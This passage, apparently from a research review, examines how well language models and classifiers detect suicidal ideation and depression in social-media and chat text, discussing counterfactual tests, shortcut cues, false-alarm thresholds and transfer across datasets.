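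Ideation was the hardest level for every method. Two models based on word counts never predicted it, and F1 for the others ranged from 0.154 for the moderation service to 0.324 for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. There were only 54 ideation posts, so a few different decisions would change these scores noticeably. The low scores may also reflect the definition of ideation, since "significant distress" could describe almost anyone who posts in a crisis forum. Krishnan and colleagues say that text alone often isn't enough to distinguish passive ideation from general distress.

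The labels for ideation posts are also less certain than the reported agreement suggests. Two other psychiatrists relabelled 20 posts, and no two ratings differed by more than one level. But a random sample of 20 would contain about two ideation posts, too few to show whether psychiatrists agree on them. The psychiatrist who labelled all 516 posts also wrote the definitions and the models' prompt, which probably gives the prompted models an advantage over the moderation service.

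Reasoning before answering didn't reliably improve accuracy. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to give a short rationale before its answer, its accuracy fell from 59% to 45% on the Reddit posts but rose from 72% to 77% on the clinician's sentences. GPT-5.5, which reasons before answering by default, was also mediocre on the posts and among the best on the sentences. The posts are long, which may give a model more chances to depart from the definitions as it reasons, though the two sets differ in other ways too.

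### Jokes that may be serious

Irony is hardest to interpret when a whole community jokes about suicide. For *FigSIM* (2026), Chen, Carrotte and colleagues labelled 1,049 memes from a Reddit forum for suicide memes. About 86% contained irony, metaphor or a pun. Annotators agreed fairly well on the severity of the suicidal content (kappa 0.65) and less well on the type of figurative language (0.56).

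Gemini 3 Pro, given a few labelled examples in its prompt, was the best model at judging severity, with a macro-F1 of 0.716 on 208 test memes. GPT-5-mini reached 0.674 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.625, while models trained only on the memes' text scored about 0.50. Gemini tended to overestimate the severity of mild memes and underestimate that of severe ones. It underestimated severity more often when the meme was figurative, even when it correctly identified the figurative language, so recognizing a metaphor is apparently not enough to judge how serious it is.

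Chen and colleagues also ran three moderation systems on the memes. The table shows the share that each flagged for suicide or self-harm:

| Severity of the meme | Azure | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| Wish to be dead | 27% | 31% | 24% |
| Suicidal ideation | 62% | 39% | 48% |
| Suicide attempt | 66% | 43% | 58% |

Azure and Llama Guard flagged memes that expressed a wish to be dead about as often as memes with no suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so their flags were almost no help in identifying passive ideation in this forum. But both are moderation systems designed to detect harmful content, and a meme can express a wish to be dead without breaking any rule.

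The severity labels describe how suicidal a meme sounds rather than how suicidal its poster was. Annotators assumed that each meme was about its poster unless it indicated otherwise. But people also share memes because they are funny, so a model that rates a meme as less severe than the annotators did may still be right about the poster.

### Reading the rest of the chat

Other messages can sometimes show what a remark means. Wang and colleagues give an example from a Chinese group chat in which one person uses the words "die" and "suicide", but a friend's reply shows that she is upset about losing a game. In another example, a man says only that he wants to "leave", but his other messages show that he has lost all sense of meaning in life. Experts rated her risk as low and his as high, whereas a system that only matched keywords would get both wrong.

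The dataset contains 13,312 chat segments from 20 public Telegram groups related to suicide. The researchers built each segment around a message with a possible signal of risk, then added nearby messages and earlier ones that people had replied to. The segments average about 19 messages from four or five people. Annotators gave each segment one of six labels, from no risk to encouraging suicide or verbal aggression. In an analysis of 442 signal words and phrases, 37.6% of the high-risk segments contained only indirect ones, such as slang and euphemisms.

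To test the value of context, Wang and colleagues gave language models either the whole segment or only the message with the signal. In a separate test, they removed the suicide-related words and phrases from the segment. The macro-F1 scores below are for models given a few labelled examples in the prompt, and the last row is for a model also fine-tuned on the dataset.

| Model | Whole segment | Signal words removed | One message only |
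|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.1 | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.1 | 75.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 84.2 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

Removing the context usually lowered scores by a few points, which hardly supports the researchers' claim that context is essential. GLM-5.1 and the prompted version of Qwen3-32B did better without it, possibly because a segment contains messages from several people and a model may attribute one person's words to another. All seven models the researchers fine-tuned lost 2.8 to 9.3 points without context, so fine-tuning may teach a model how to use the surrounding messages as well as which words go with each label.

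The experiment probably understates the value of context in ordinary conversation. Everyone in these groups had joined a chat related to suicide, so "leave" is more likely to mean death there than elsewhere. The researchers also excluded segments on which annotators couldn't agree, and some of those may have needed even more context.

Models that had read only the first 30% of a segment already recognised most harmless conversations, but they recognised suicide attempts poorly until they had read most of the text. This is partly because the labels describe the whole segment. If someone mentions an attempt only in the last message, the earlier messages may not reveal it. A system that monitors live conversations has the same problem, so a decision based on the first few messages may come too early.

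### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

When the text remains ambiguous, the right decision depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose a writer has probability p of being suicidal, a false alarm costs A and a miss costs M. Flagging the writer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, because it is a mistake only if they are not suicidal. Not flagging them has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

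p > A / (A + M).

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%. The rule assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate and that correct decisions cause no harm.

A missed case can end in death, which favors a low threshold for flagging, but false alarms also do harm. Krishnan and colleagues mention unwarranted involuntary psychiatric evaluations and the loss of a place where someone felt safe to talk. Either can discourage people from seeking help later. Too many alarms can also exhaust the staff who review them, making them more likely to overlook a real case. According to Schoene and colleagues, attempting suicide is illegal in 25 countries, so a flag could expose someone there to prosecution.

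Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when few of the people it screens are suicidal. Suppose a program with 90% recall and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom are suicidal. It finds 90 of the 100 suicidal people and wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 8% of its 1,080 flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the specificity would have to be about 99.1%.

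The program may still be useful with a precision of 8%. With a threshold of 5%, it may be worth checking on everyone it flags if the check is gentle and takes few resources. The same precision would be much harder to justify if every flag led to a police visit. The harm from a false alarm depends largely on how the operator responds, so a single threshold can't suit both responses.

### Asking a model to be more sensitive

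A common way to reduce misses is to tell a language model to flag anything doubtful. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three prompts. One asked for a balanced professional judgement, one for a conservative judgement, and one for an "ultra-sensitive" judgement that counted any ambiguous text as suicidal. The team used r/SuicideWatch posts as positives, r/teenagers posts as negatives, and an expanded version of DeepSuiMind with 1,605 texts.

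The Reddit test set has almost equal numbers of posts from the two forums, so the reported recall and F1 reveal how many r/teenagers posts GPT-5 must have flagged:

| Prompt for GPT-5 | r/SuicideWatch flagged | r/teenagers flagged | DeepSuiMind flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced | 85% | 14% | 52% |
| Conservative | 90% | 15% | 56% |
| Ultra-sensitive | 100% | 82% | 99% |

With the ultra-sensitive prompt, GPT-5 flagged 99% of the DeepSuiMind texts, which hint at suicide, but it also flagged four out of five ordinary posts from r/teenagers. The gap between these two rates shrank from 38 percentage points to 17. GPT-5's F1 on Reddit fell from 85.4% to 71.0%, and flagging every post would score 67%. The high recall on DeepSuiMind therefore doesn't show that the new prompt helped the model recognise hidden intent.

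If these rates held among 10,000 people, 100 of them suicidal, the balanced prompt would find 85 of the 100 and raise about 1,400 false alarms. The ultra-sensitive prompt would find all 100 but raise about 8,100 false alarms. Each additional case found would bring about 440 more false alarms, so the change would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 440 times as harmful as a false alarm. The rates would certainly differ in practice, because forum membership is only a proxy label and some teenagers who post in r/teenagers are suicidal.

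The wording of a prompt's criteria can matter more than whether it asks the model to be conservative or balanced. The conservative prompt produced slightly more flags than the balanced one, probably because it listed indirect signs of risk and told the model to lean towards "suicide" when several appeared together. In *Beyond the Flag*, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the higher level when in doubt raised its macro-F1 from 0.508 to 0.526. That instruction should cause fewer false alarms in a crisis forum, where most posts are in the upper levels, than among the general public.

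A different model can reduce both kinds of error. With the balanced prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 94% of the DeepSuiMind texts and only about 6% of the r/teenagers posts, much better than GPT-5 on both. The texts must therefore contain information that GPT-5 didn't use well under that prompt, although some of it may be the style of machine-written texts or the usual topics of the two forums.

But no model or prompt can distinguish between people who write the same thing, just as none can detect depression in a cheerful message that gives no sign of it. Suppose 100 people send the message "I can't do this anymore", and 10 of them are suicidal while the others are revising for exams. Depending on how sensitive the prompt is, the model will either flag all 100, raising 90 false alarms, or flag none and miss the 10 who are suicidal.

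### When a question helps

Context can distinguish between people who have sent the same message. Earlier messages may show that "this" is a chemistry course. A date can show that suicidal thoughts are in the past, a source can show that the words are a lyric, and a name can show that the writer is worried about a friend. Passive ideation is harder to resolve from context because it is often unclear how strong the wish to die is and whether the person might act on it, which a clinician would ask about.

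Suppose someone asks all 100 people directly whether they are thinking about suicide. Eight of the 10 suicidal people say yes, and so do four of the other 90, perhaps because they are joking or misunderstood the question. Two-thirds of the 12 who say yes are suicidal, compared with a tenth of the original group. Of the 88 who say no, only two are suicidal, or 2.3%. With a threshold of 5%, it was right to flag all 100 people before asking, but once they have answered, it is right to flag only the 12 who said yes.

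The question is much less useful if people conceal their thoughts. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 study of psychiatric inpatients in which 78% of those who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts the last time they discussed them. That figure doesn't apply to suicidal people in general, because patients who admitted such thoughts may have received more protection and survived. If only two of the 10 suicidal people in the example said yes, the other eight would be among the 94 who said no. The risk among those 94 would be 8.5%, barely lower than the 10% before anyone asked and still above the threshold.

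## Testing a classifier with altered sentences

A researcher can test a classifier by changing an old post and running the classifier on it again, even if nobody can ask the writer what they meant. For example, changing "My antidepressants aren't working" to "My brother's antidepressants aren't working" tests whether the classifier's output depends on whose treatment has failed.

The researcher changes one thing in a text, works out the correct output for the new text, and checks whether the classifier produces it. The test requires no access to the training data or the classifier's inner workings, so it also works on commercial products.

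### Three types of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this idea from software engineering and called their version CheckList. It has three types of test, shown here with invented examples about depression:

| Type | What the researcher does | Example | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple texts with known answers | "I used to be depressed, but I've been well for years." | The text isn't flagged |
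| Invariance | Makes a change that shouldn't matter | "I've barely slept since we moved to Leeds" becomes "… to Denver" | The output stays the same |
| Directional | Makes a change that should push the output one way | Adds "I've stopped enjoying anything" to a post | The probability of depression doesn't fall |

Only the minimum functionality test needs labels. The other two compare a classifier's outputs before and after a change to the text, so researchers can run them on any collection of posts.

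Ribeiro and colleagues used the tests on sentiment models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa that were 92.7% and 94.8% accurate on a standard benchmark. BERT misclassified 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and RoBERTa misclassified 7.2%. BERT misclassified 38.8% of sentences that contrasted the writer's opinion with other people's, and RoBERTa misclassified 30.0%. For sentences that contrasted a past opinion with a present one, the error rates were 18.8% and 11.0%. These models are old and the sentences were about airlines, but a depression classifier has to make the same distinctions to tell whether a post describes the writer's own current distress.

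### What the DECK tests found

Novikova and Shkaruta (2022), in *DECK*, wrote 23 tests of these types for depression classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on three datasets, then ran the tests on the models. The first dataset had about 23,500 tweets, and the positive ones came from people who had reported a diagnosis. The second had 546 tweets, half about depression and half about five other diseases, such as cancer and stroke. The third was DAIC-WOZ, split into single utterances.

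| Tests | Change to the text | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 2 invariance | Swap "he" and "she" | The label changes |
| 3 minimum functionality | Replace "I" with "they", "he" or "she" in non-depressed texts | The model labels the text depressed |
| 1 minimum functionality | Replace third-person pronouns with "I" in depressed texts | The model labels the text not depressed |
| 9 directional | Add a sentence reporting a PHQ-9 symptom | Confidence in depression falls by more than 0.1 |
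| 8 directional | Add a sentence denying a PHQ-9 symptom | Confidence in depression rises by more than 0.1 |

These criteria are so lenient that a program calling every text "not depressed" with the same confidence would pass 22 of the 23 tests, failing only the one on depressed texts. A high pass rate therefore doesn't show that a model understands symptoms, though a low one does reveal a problem. Novikova and Shkaruta similarly recommend the tests for finding weaknesses rather than strengths.

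All the models did well on the test that swapped "he" and "she", with pass rates between 94.5% and 100%. These rates appear to include texts with neither pronoun, which pass automatically.

Novikova and Shkaruta conclude from the other pronoun tests that the models rely on "I" to detect depression, because pass rates on these tests rose and fell with ordinary accuracy. But the tests don't compare a model's output before and after the change. For two of the models trained on the diagnosis tweets, the published accuracy, F1 and AUC are enough to work out the missing "before" figures:

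| Share classified correctly | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-depressed tweets, original | 60.2% | 66.8% |
| Non-depressed tweets, "I" replaced | 60.2% to 62.1% | 69.1% to 70.2% |
| Depressed tweets, original | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| Depressed tweets, third person replaced with "I" | 81.6% | 86.0% |

These two models seem to have relied very little on pronouns. Replacing every "I" with a third-person pronoun changed the results by less than four percentage points. Replacing third-person pronouns with "I" made almost no difference, perhaps partly because few depressed tweets contained them. The pass rates followed ordinary accuracy because they measured little else.

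One interview result appears to contradict this. RoBERTa recognised only about 8% of the original depressed utterances, yet *DECK* reports that its pass rate after the change to "I" was 92% in the main text and 100% in the appendix. A reporting error is more likely than so large an effect, since RoBERTa would fail about 92% of the tests if the change made no difference.

The directional tests revealed more serious problems. The table shows pass rates for models trained on the diagnosis tweets:

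| Added sentence | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports low mood or hopelessness | 88% | 68% | 78% |
| Reports trouble sleeping or sleeping too much | 78% | 66% | 70% |
| Reports suicidal thoughts | 37% | 61% | 73% |
| Reports enjoying activities | 36% | 66% | 75% |
| Reports feeling rested | 37% | 67% | 80% |
| Denies suicidal thoughts | 47% | 64% | 66% |

Adding an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts lowered BERT's confidence in depression by more than 0.1 for 63% of the tweets. Across all the datasets, every model had its lowest average pass rate on suicidal ideation, but only BERT's was much lower than its averages for other symptoms (56%, against 67% to 69%). ALBERT's was half a percentage point below its next lowest average. The averages for suicidal ideation also came from only two tests.

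The models might have done even worse with other sentences. Novikova and Shkaruta kept a symptom sentence only if at least two of the three models classified it as depressed, which excluded descriptions that most of the models missed. They also tested only the best training run for each model. In six runs on the diagnosis tweets, RoBERTa's F1 averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so another run could have given very different results.

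### Training on the test sentences

Novikova and Shkaruta then added sentences from each model's worst directional tests to its training texts, retrained it and tested it on the other datasets. F1 rose in all 14 comparisons, by up to 54 points, and they conclude that the tests help models generalise. These are five of the comparisons, with the F1 of a program that flags every text added in the last column:

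| Trained on | Tested on | Model | F1 before | F1 after | Flags every text |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disease tweets | Diagnosis tweets | RoBERTa | 44.5 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Disease tweets | Interviews | RoBERTa | 24.0 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| Interviews | Diagnosis tweets | RoBERTa | 11.8 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| Diagnosis tweets | Interviews | ALBERT | 36.6 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| Diagnosis tweets | Disease tweets | RoBERTa | 70.7 | 80.0 | about 67 |

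In the first two rows, the new scores (68.96 and 45.89) are the same, to two decimal places, as the scores for flagging every text as depressed, so the retrained model almost certainly did that. None of the ten results on the diagnosis tweets and interviews was higher than the score for flagging everything. The retrained models probably just flagged more texts, which raises F1 sharply when a model previously flagged very few.

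The four results on the disease tweets are more encouraging because all of them beat flagging every tweet. But only two of the gains were statistically significant, and the dataset is small. The dataset is also an odd test of depression detection, since a model can do well by recognising which disease a tweet names.

Training on edited texts has worked better on other tasks. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes a method that replaces the words that justify a label with their antonyms and gives the new texts the opposite label. A traditional classifier's accuracy dropped by 10% to 37% on texts edited by people, but adding the new examples to its training raised accuracy on such texts by 12% to 25%. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues,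 2023) reports that edited medical narratives were used to make diagnosis classifiers less dependent on which caregiver had written the notes, and accuracy on data from elsewhere improved.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that edited training texts can also create new shortcuts. If everyone who rewrites a sad post as a happy one adds "these days", a classifier may learn to treat "these days" as a sign that the writer is well. Researchers also need fresh sentences for testing, because a model may have memorised the ones it trained on.

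### Crossing the keyword with distress

A crossed test set contains every combination of a surface cue and the thing the classifier is supposed to detect. Here the cue is the keyword "depression", and the target is distress that the writer currently feels:

| | Distress present | Distress absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Keyword present** | "I've enjoyed nothing for weeks, not even my course on depression." | "I've enjoyed everything for weeks, even my course on depression." |
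| **Keyword absent** | "I've enjoyed nothing for weeks, not even my course on bird migration." | "I've enjoyed everything for weeks, even my course on bird migration." |

Suppose there are 100 sentences of each kind. A rule that flags the keyword flags the 200 sentences in the top row and clears the 200 in the bottom row. It is right about 100 in each row, so its accuracy is 50%, compared with 92.5% for the keyword rule on ordinary data in the opening section. Any other rule that uses only the keyword would also score 50%, because it gives the same answer to both kinds of sentence in each row, and that answer is right for only one of them.

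The keyword rule and random guessing both score about 50%, so telling them apart requires the results for each of the four cells. The keyword rule gets everything right in two cells and everything wrong in the other two, whereas guessing gets about half right in each. A perfect score shows that the classifier didn't depend on this keyword, but it may have used tone instead, since "enjoyed nothing" sounds negative and "enjoyed everything" sounds positive. Testing for that requires another crossed set, with cheerful descriptions of distress and gloomy texts by people who are well.

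Researchers can also reverse the link between cue and label instead of breaking it. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, using texts that expressed four emotional states. They added "honestly" to all the excited texts, two-thirds of the joyful ones, a third of the amused ones and none of the neutral ones. BERT was 91.4% accurate on test texts with the same pattern, but 20.3% accurate when the pattern was reversed, below the 25% expected from guessing.

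BERT can learn a cue that has nothing to do with emotion. But Zhou and colleagues planted an unusually strong cue, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how much classifiers rely on the weaker cues in real depression data.

### The keyword effect

The crossed set also allows a finer measurement than right or wrong. The keyword effect is the average change in a classifier's output when a researcher inserts the keyword and keeps the meaning that matters for the label fixed. If xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are versions of text i with and without the keyword, f is the classifier's probability of distress and there are n pairs, the effect is

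K = (1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ⁺) − f(xᵢ⁻)].

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) define the same kind of quantity for any concept in a text, such as gender or work experience, and call it the causal concept effect. The difference for a single pair is the individual effect.

Suppose a classifier gives these average probabilities of distress:

| | Distress present | Distress absent |
|---|---:|---:|
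| Keyword present | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Keyword absent | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The keyword raises the probability by 0.35 when distress is present and 0.50 when it is absent, so K, the average, is 0.425. Distress raises the probability by 0.30 with the keyword and 0.45 without it, an average of 0.375. The keyword therefore affects the probability slightly more than distress does. If every sentence gets the average probability for its cell, then with a cutoff of 0.5 the classifier is wrong only in the top-right cell, and its accuracy is 75%.

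K should be close to 0 only if the keyword adds no relevant information. Inserting "I'm depressed" into a post adds information about the writer's state, so a higher output is appropriate. Researchers also need to check the effect on each text, because a keyword that raises the output for half the texts and lowers it for the rest can have an average effect of 0.

A prompted language model's output can also change with irrelevant details of the instruction. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin had 11 open models rate each PHQ-8 symptom with a letter from A to D, then reversed the letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". The share of participants flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points and by as much as 85. A keyword effect measured with one prompt may not hold for another, so the measurement is worth repeating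 with several.

A small effect for one keyword doesn't rule out a large effect for several together. *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in BehavDep, a model that uses several kinds of behavioural evidence. Changing one behavioural concept rarely altered the model's decision, but changing several consistently switched it from "depressive" to "normal". The paper presents this as evidence that the model combines many signs of depression, as a clinician would. However, a classifier that relied on "therapist", "dose" and "insomnia" as interchangeable shortcuts would behave the same way.

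### Searching for unsuspected shortcuts

A crossed test set can only check a cue that somebody has thought of. UNMASK, a system that Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe in *UNMASK*, searches for suspicious cues automatically and then checks whether a classifier uses them. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text has the pattern.
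2. The system runs that code on a sample of the training data. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the sample and again in another.
3. It looks at texts that have the pattern but not the associated label. If the classifier wrongly predicts that label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the next step.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning.
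5. The system compares the classifier's outputs before and after. It counts the pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

The confirmed patterns can then guide retraining, for example by balancing the training data so that each pattern is equally common with every label.

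Ravuru and Srivastava first tried this on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their search narrowed 625 candidate patterns to 10. BERT used nine of these and RoBERTa used six. Removing the overlap in words between the two sentences lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 points. The pattern most strongly associated with a label failed the final check for both models, but only 27 pairs of texts were usable for that pattern, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

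In a dataset of toxic comments, both models used all ten patterns, including mentions of religion and ethnicity. Rebalancing the data raised BERT's accuracy for the group it classified least accurately from 59% to 72%. In film reviews, BERT depended on none of the 13 patterns UNMASK tested, which were made up of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. The rewritten reviews kept their sentiment, so the other words still supported the same answer.

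The effects are partly uncertain because some edits changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the inference edits and found that five had done so, though all five were borderline. If that rate is typical, even a perfect model could show an average fall of up to 10 points, well above the 3-point threshold. Most of the measured effects on this task were between 7 and 15 points. The toxicity edits were better, with one error in 50, and their effects were much larger. But the system usually removed several patterns from a comment at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of the individual pattern.

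Ravuru and Srivastava did not test UNMASK on mental-health text. It could probably find cues such as the links and pronoun counts in Reddit datasets, because simple code can detect them. They acknowledge that it can't find shortcuts based on topic or style, which are likely to matter more when the depressed texts come from a depression forum. Step 4 would also be difficult, because a language model can't confirm that a rewritten post still comes from a depressed person.

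### What makes an edit valid

A test with edited texts is only as good as its edits. The correct label for the new text has to be certain, the text has to sound like something a person would write, and nothing else that affects the label may change. Each condition is easy to break:

| Condition | Edit that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The new label is certain | Adding "I have very poor appetite all the time" to a cheerful post |
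| The text stays natural | Adding "I love doing all my activities!" to a desperate post |
| Nothing else changes | Changing "I'm exhausted" to "I'm exhausted from marathon training" to test the effect of exercise words |

The two added sentences come from DECK. The one about appetite reports a symptom, but a single symptom isn't enough to show that the writer is depressed. The one about activities contradicts the rest of the post, and a reader might take it as sarcasm. The marathon gives a reason for the exhaustion other than depression, so a lower output would be reasonable even if the classifier ignored exercise words themselves.

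A restaurant review is much easier to edit. In Abraham and D'Oosterlinck's *CEBaB* (2022), people edited one aspect of a review, such as the food or the noise. If an edit turns praise for the food into a complaint that it was inedible, everyone can agree on what changed. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) reports that the edits expanded the dataset from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts, and that five crowd workers rated the sentiment of each.

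One sentence rarely determines whether a post should be labelled as showing depression. Removing a report of insomnia from a post that describes six symptoms leaves five, which may still be enough for a diagnosis. The solution is to test the classifier on questions that can be answered from a single sentence, such as whether it reports poor sleep, who slept poorly and whether the problem is current. For example, the classifier should detect current insomnia in "I haven't slept properly all month" but not in "I slept badly all through 2019", whether or not either writer is depressed.

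Sentences for such tests could come from ReDSM5, in which a psychologist labelled sentences for individual symptoms. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) reports that ReDSM5 has 1,379 different sentences labelled with at least one symptom. Depressed mood appears in 364 of them, but changes in movement, such as restlessness or slowness, appear in only 35. Tests for some symptoms would therefore need newly written sentences.

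Even for a simple change of tense, the correct label depends on how annotators treat the past. *Before the Labels* (2026) reports that 27.8% of the clinical-note passages labelled as present suicidal ideation contained markers of past events. Under those labels, changing "wants to die" to "wanted to die" wouldn't reliably change the correct answer. A test of past versus present needs its own rule about time, which annotators should follow and the classifier's prompt should state.

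Some edits change how a whole story sounds but keep its facts. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinical voice and in voices that reflected a patient's economic circumstances or culture. In one case, eight of 11 language models chose Pick's disease for the clinical version, and eight chose Lewy body dementia for the cultural one. The study concerned general medicine, but a similar test could show whether a classifier recognises the same depressive symptoms in different dialects or styles. The test would be valid only if each retelling kept every symptom, its duration and its severity.

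Toker and colleagues avoid hand-editing by having a language model write both versions of a text from a list of facts. Between versions, they change one fact and any others that depend on it, but keep the writer's persona and the template the same. They therefore know what each text was meant to contain. The drawback is that the texts are synthetic, like those in DeepSuiMind.

### Who should judge the edits

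Letting the models under test help choose the sentences, as DECK did, hides their blind spots, so the sentences should be chosen without them. Crowd workers can judge whether a restaurant review is positive, but those who labelled PRIMATE were often wrong about loss of interest. Clinicians are better placed to judge whether an edit adds or removes a symptom. When a text depends on a particular community's humour or reserve, people from that community should judge it too. Veterans, for example, recognised distress in other veterans that outsiders had underestimated.

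At least two people should judge each version separately, without knowing which is the original or how the classifier labeled it. They should record what the text reports, who it is about, when the events happened and whether the wording seems natural. A pair is suitable for the main test if the judges agree that only the intended feature changed. Researchers should count and report the pairs they reject, because a test made up only of clear cases gives little evidence about ambiguous ones.

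## Testing a classifier on other data, against other measures and from the inside

Altering sentences reveals a shortcut only if a researcher or a search program has identified the cue to alter. A transfer test can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset and score it on another, where the accidental links between wording and label are probably different. The F1 scores of Pirina and Çöltekin's forum-trained models fell from above 90 to about 56 in a test of this kind.

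### Forcing predictions through nine symptoms

Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, tried to build a classifier that would still work on other data. Nine small models each estimate whether a post reports a different PHQ-9 symptom, and another model uses only those nine scores for each post to decide whether the user is depressed. That final model never receives the words of the posts, so it has less opportunity to learn the habits of a particular forum.

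To train the symptom models, the researchers searched posts for patterns such as "can't sleep", then discarded matches that were cheerful, hypothetical, negated or about someone else. The negative examples included posts that mentioned sleep without matching a pattern, and real reports with "I" changed to "she", much like the pronoun edits in DECK.

They compared this classifier with a standard BERT model on three Reddit datasets. RSDD, collected by Yates and colleagues, uses self-reported diagnoses and leaves out posts in mental health forums. eRisk also uses self-reported diagnoses but keeps those posts. TRT is a rebuilt version of Wolohan and colleagues' dataset, with users of r/depression as positives and users of r/AskReddit as controls.

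| Trained on | Tested on | BERT AUC | Symptom model AUC | BERT F1 | Symptom model F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| TRT | TRT | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
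| TRT | RSDD | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

BERT had a higher F1 than the symptom model whenever they were trained and tested on the same dataset, averaging 0.69 against 0.55. When they were tested on a different dataset, the symptom model averaged 0.43 and BERT 0.36. But about 87% of that advantage came from the two transfers in which the models had trained on TRT, and they were almost level in the other four. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the r/AskReddit controls rarely complained about their lives, so BERT learned to treat ordinary complaints as depression.

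A variant of the symptom model supports the idea that BERT was using shortcuts. The researchers gave the second stage one extra number per post, which could encode anything that helped classification. This was enough for the model to learn something that helped within a dataset but hurt outside it. On eRisk, adding the number raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.73. When the model was trained on TRT and tested on RSDD, adding the number lowered F1 from 0.35 to 0.21 and AUC from 0.78 to 0.59.

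On 900 posts labelled by annotators, the symptom models' F1 ranged from 0.87 for eating problems to 0.54 for loss of interest, partly because the models misclassified remarks such as "I completely lost my interest in him". All three datasets use proxy labels from Reddit, so transferring well between them doesn't show that a model detects depression. A classifier restricted to reported symptoms is also of little help in detecting depression in people who don't report any.

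### A good ranking with a bad cutoff

BERT's worst F1 in the table is 0.15, but its AUC on the same test is 0.84, almost the same as the symptom model's. This means BERT still ranked depressed users above controls most of the time. Flagging everyone in eRisk would give an F1 of about 0.22, so a model that ranks people this well can score 0.15 only if it flags very few of them. The cutoff was too high, and lowering it would have recovered much of the lost F1.

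In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin tested whether such repairs carry over to new interviews. Lin treated each of 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method as a separate rater, adjusted these raters on DAIC-WOZ, and applied the adjustments to the 86 automated interviews in E-DAIC. Subtracting each rater's average overestimate overcorrected, so the typical rater flagged only 23% of participants when 34% had screened positive. A cutoff chosen to flag the right share of DAIC-WOZ participants worked better. It flagged 37% of E-DAIC participants, with a median recall of 72%.

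Setting the cutoff with labels from 40 participants in the new interviews helped more, raising average accuracy on the others from 59% to 75%. After this adjustment, two randomly chosen raters still disagreed about one participant in five. A new cutoff can't improve a classifier that ranks people poorly, because it can only correct how many people are flagged, not their order.

### When the labels mean different things

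A classifier can also fail a transfer test because the two datasets define depression differently. In Kelley and colleagues' Twitter study, only half the people whom the keyword labelled as depressed met the questionnaire's cutoff. A classifier that reproduced the keyword label perfectly would therefore have 50% precision against the questionnaire, even if it used no shortcuts beyond those built into the label.

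Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, found that depression classifiers performed substantially worse when moved between platforms, and that confounding factors can make researchers overestimate performance. *Then and Now* (2022) notes that labels can also mismatch posts over time, because researchers often attach one disclosed diagnosis to posts from a period of variable length, during which the writer's condition may have changed.

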